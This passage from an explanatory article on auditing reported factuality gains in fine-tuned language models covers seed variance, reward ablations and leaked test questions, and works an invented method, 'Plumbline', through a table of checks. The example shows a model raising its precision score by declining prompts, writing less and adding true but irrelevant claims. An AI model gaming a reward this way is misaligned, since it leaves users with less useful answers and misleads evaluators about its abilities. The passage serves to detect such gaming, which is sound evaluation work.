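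Researchers disagree about why random rewards can raise scores. Wu and colleagues blame leaked questions, because only correct rewards gave steady gains on newly generated arithmetic. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can make a model's existing abilities more usable. The effect is unreliable. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards harmed reasoning. Developers therefore need to train a control for their own model, because they can't assume the effect will be the same size as in another study.

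Luck in training is another possible cause. Each run depends on a seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. When Singh compared two ways of compressing a model, changing only the random sample of text used to calibrate both reversed which method did better in 5 of 8 comparisons.

Training several times and treating each run as one observation helps show whether a gain holds across runs. Suppose three runs change the factuality score by 5, 2 and −1 points. The average gain is 2 points, but its 95% interval runs from −5.5 to 9.5. Extra test questions can't narrow the interval much because the variation comes from training. The evidence for a gain is weaker if the interval includes zero or if a paper reports only its best run.

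If the reward has several terms, the developer should also retrain the model with each term removed in turn. A gain that remains without the factuality term did not depend on it. This test can miss the effect of terms that serve the same purpose. For example, if either a length penalty or a relevance bonus is enough to prevent padding, removing just one will seem to change nothing.

An easier check to run first is to score the tuned and untuned models' answers with the training reward. Amatya and colleagues found that FLAME's reward ranked the untuned model's answers above those of the model trained with FLAME. FactGRPO's reward ranked the answers of the model trained with it above other models' answers, but only because the other models' answers failed its format check.

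### An invented method taken through the checks

Plumbline and all its figures are invented for this example. The method trains a small model with a reward for precision, relevance and format. The test has 500 prompts, each for a short article. The untuned model answers all of them with 20 claims per answer, and evidence supports 50% of the claims. The Plumbline model declines 100 prompts and answers the other 400 with 12 claims each, and evidence supports 65% of those claims. Its developers announce a gain of 15 percentage points.

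| Check | What changes | Plumbline precision (%) | Comparison precision (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Nothing | 65 | 50 | 15 |
| Equal coverage | The untuned model keeps its 400 most confident answers | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Forced answers | Both models answer all 500 prompts | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Relevance | Irrelevant claims no longer count | 57 | 49 | 8 |
| Equal length | Only the first 10 relevant claims in each untuned answer count | 57 | 52 | 5 |
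| Leaked questions | 100 suspect prompts drop out | 55 | 51 | 4 |
| Paraphrase and repetition | Three new wordings, four attempts at each | 54.5 | 51 | 3.5 |
| New judge and evidence | Another model checks claims against other documents | 48 | 45 | 3 |
| Control model | The comparison is a model tuned on unrelated data | 48 | 46.5 | 1.5 |
| Five seeds | Averages over five runs of each | 47.2 | 46.7 | 0.5 |
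| No precision term | The comparison is Plumbline without that part of its reward | 47.2 | 47.0 | 0.2 |

Ten of the 15 points came from declining prompts, writing less and adding true but irrelevant claims, so they should be discounted even if the benchmark is sound. The shuffling test would have revealed the irrelevant claims, since the Plumbline answers still score 60% when each is paired with the wrong prompt. The number of supported, relevant facts per answer also falls, from 8.8 to 5.7.

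The gain was 9 points on the suspect prompts, whose subjects appear in the tuning data, and 4 points on the rest. The developers had happened to publish the best of five training runs. Across the five, Plumbline's lead over its control was 1.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from −0.5 to 1.5.

They also reported no significant loss of other abilities. On 1,855 new questions, the model loses 115 correct answers and gains 95, a drop of 1.1 points. McNemar's test gives a probability of about 10% for a drop at least this large if tuning did no harm, so their claim was accurate. But the 90% confidence interval includes a drop of up to 2.4 points, so the model fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points.

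Plumbline may still suit someone who wants short, cautious articles, because it cuts unsupported claims from 10 per answer to 4.8 even when it has to answer everything. But they could get much of the same benefit without training, by trimming the untuned model's answers and withholding the doubtful ones.

A real audit would need a confidence interval on every row, since a change from 3.5 points to 3 on 400 prompts could easily be noise. The size of each step also depends on the order of the checks. If the developers had trimmed the answers before removing irrelevant claims, length would have accounted for a different share of the 15 points.
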